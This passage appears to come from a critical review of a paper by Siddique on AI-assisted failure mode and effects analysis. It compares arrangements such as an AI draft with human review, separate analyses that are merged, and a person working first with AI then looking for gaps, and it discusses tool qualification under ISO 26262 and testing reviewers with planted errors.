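Siddique sets a at 0.65 and h at 0.85, so the AI and the reviewer together find about 68%, compared with 85% for an unaided person. Siddique acknowledges that the numbers are illustrative estimates, not measurements from safety engineering. Siddique also cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI reduced performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond its abilities. The experiment supports the concern that AI can make skilled people do worse, but it doesn't measure the four mechanisms.

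Siddique then compares four ways to divide the work between people and AI. A company can have AI draft the analysis, have people and AI work separately and then merge their results, limit AI to tasks such as formatting and cross-referencing, or have a person finish the analysis before asking AI to find gaps. The last two columns apply Siddique's formulas to one person with the full time and with 40% less time.

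| Arrangement | Siddique's result | One person, full time | One person, 40% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 85% | 85% | 51% |
| AI drafts, person reviews | 68% | 70% | 68% |
| Separate analyses, then merged | 88% | 84% | 76% |
| AI does only formatting and similar work | 84% | 84% | 50% |
| Person first, then AI looks for gaps | 90% | 90% | 67% |

The published comparison favours the alternatives in two ways. First, the 88% for separate analyses assumes three people, while the 68% for an AI draft assumes one. By the same formula, three people working separately without AI would also find about 88%, so nearly all of that result comes from the extra people. Second, the comparison applies the cut in working time to the 68% but not to the 90% for starting with a person. If managers cut the time in both cases, starting with a person is no better than starting with an AI draft. Siddique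 plausibly argues that AI drafts tempt managers to cut the time, but managers who know that AI will look for gaps afterwards might do the same.

The paper also gives the wrong threshold for using AI drafts safely. It states that the AI must find at least 74% of failures for one reviewer to match the unaided person, but the formula gives 84%.

A person may find fewer than the 85% of failures assumed earlier. The two hospital teams described above each found about 50 failures, with 17 in common. If the teams worked independently and every failure was equally easy to find, there were about 50 × 50 / 17 ≈ 147 failures, and each team found about a third. If a person finds 34% of failures and the AI finds 65%, the formulas give 66% for an AI draft with review, 55% for a person followed by AI, and 72% for separate analyses. These figures are rough, but they show that an AI draft could improve on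 human work when people find few failures on their own. Separate analyses do well under both sets of assumptions.

Working separately also makes it possible to estimate how many failure modes both lists missed, based on how much they overlap. Suppose engineers at the motor plant list 60 failure modes, a model lists 50, and 40 are on both lists. The merged list has 70 entries, while the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 40 = 75, so about five are probably still missing. The true number could be higher if the engineers and the model tend to overlook the same things. The estimate would be invalid if the engineers had seen the model's list first, because they might have copied the 40 shared entries.

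The same method works for ratings. Rating all 300 rows of a table twice would take a lot of time, so engineers could rate only a random sample of 60 rows, plus every row whose effect might include an injury, before seeing the model's ratings. The random sample would show how often the model and the engineers disagree.

### Qualifying the tool or the way people use it

Siddique concludes that companies should qualify workflows instead of tools. Two FMEA tables can look identical even if one came from engineers' thorough analysis and the other from an AI draft that they only edited. Siddique therefore suggests that safety assessors ask which arrangement the company used for each task, whether the AI is good enough for that arrangement, and where the claims in the table came from. An assessor could answer the last question for the motor line only if the company had kept the model's original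 draft.

Siddique criticises the draft annex on AI tools in TS 22440 for treating outputs as either correct or incorrect. Under this approach, a list that omits a dangerous failure would not count as a malfunction if every entry were correct, yet it could stop the team from looking further. Siddique also criticises current tool qualification as suited to deterministic tools.

There is a good case for keeping the existing approach. ISO 26262 already requires companies to assess whether a tool could leave an error undetected, so a company can treat a missing failure mode as a tool error if it specifies that the list must be complete. Companies also evaluate each use of a tool separately under the standard, and the detection level depends on the surrounding work. A team that makes its own list first has better grounds for a high detection level than one that edits the model's list. Auditors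 know the procedure, and Validas' *Tool Qualification for High-Risk AI Applications* applies it to AI tools, although Validas sells tool qualification and so has an interest in its use. Workflow qualification has no established tests, and a company can't yet calculate a reliable pass mark from Siddique's estimated parameters.

The existing procedure is weakest when a company assumes that its reviewers are as alert with the tool as without it. The company can instead measure their performance under normal conditions and use the result as evidence for the detection level. As in the FMEA trial suggested earlier, it would plant known errors, including missing failure modes, and count how many the reviewers catch in the time they usually have. If they catch 59 out of 59 planted errors, the company can be 95% confident that they catch at least 95% of errors of that kind, because a team with a true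 rate of 95% would do so only about 5% of the time. If they catch 19 out of 20, their true rate could plausibly be as low as 75%.

Such a test would address the main concern behind workflow qualification without requiring a new standard. Its result would apply only to the arrangement the company tested. If managers halved the review time or the supplier replaced the model, the company would have to repeat the test.
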